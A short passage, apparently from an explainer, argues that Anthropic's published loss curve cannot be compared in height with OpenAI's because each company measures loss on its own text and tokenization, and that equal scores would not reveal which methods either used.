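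This doesn't establish that Anthropic has matched OpenAI or found the same methods. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. To find out whether Anthropic has matched OpenAI, both companies would have to test their base models on the same text and correct for how each divides it into tokens. Equal scores still wouldn't show whether Anthropic had found OpenAI's methods, relied on different ones or used more compute.
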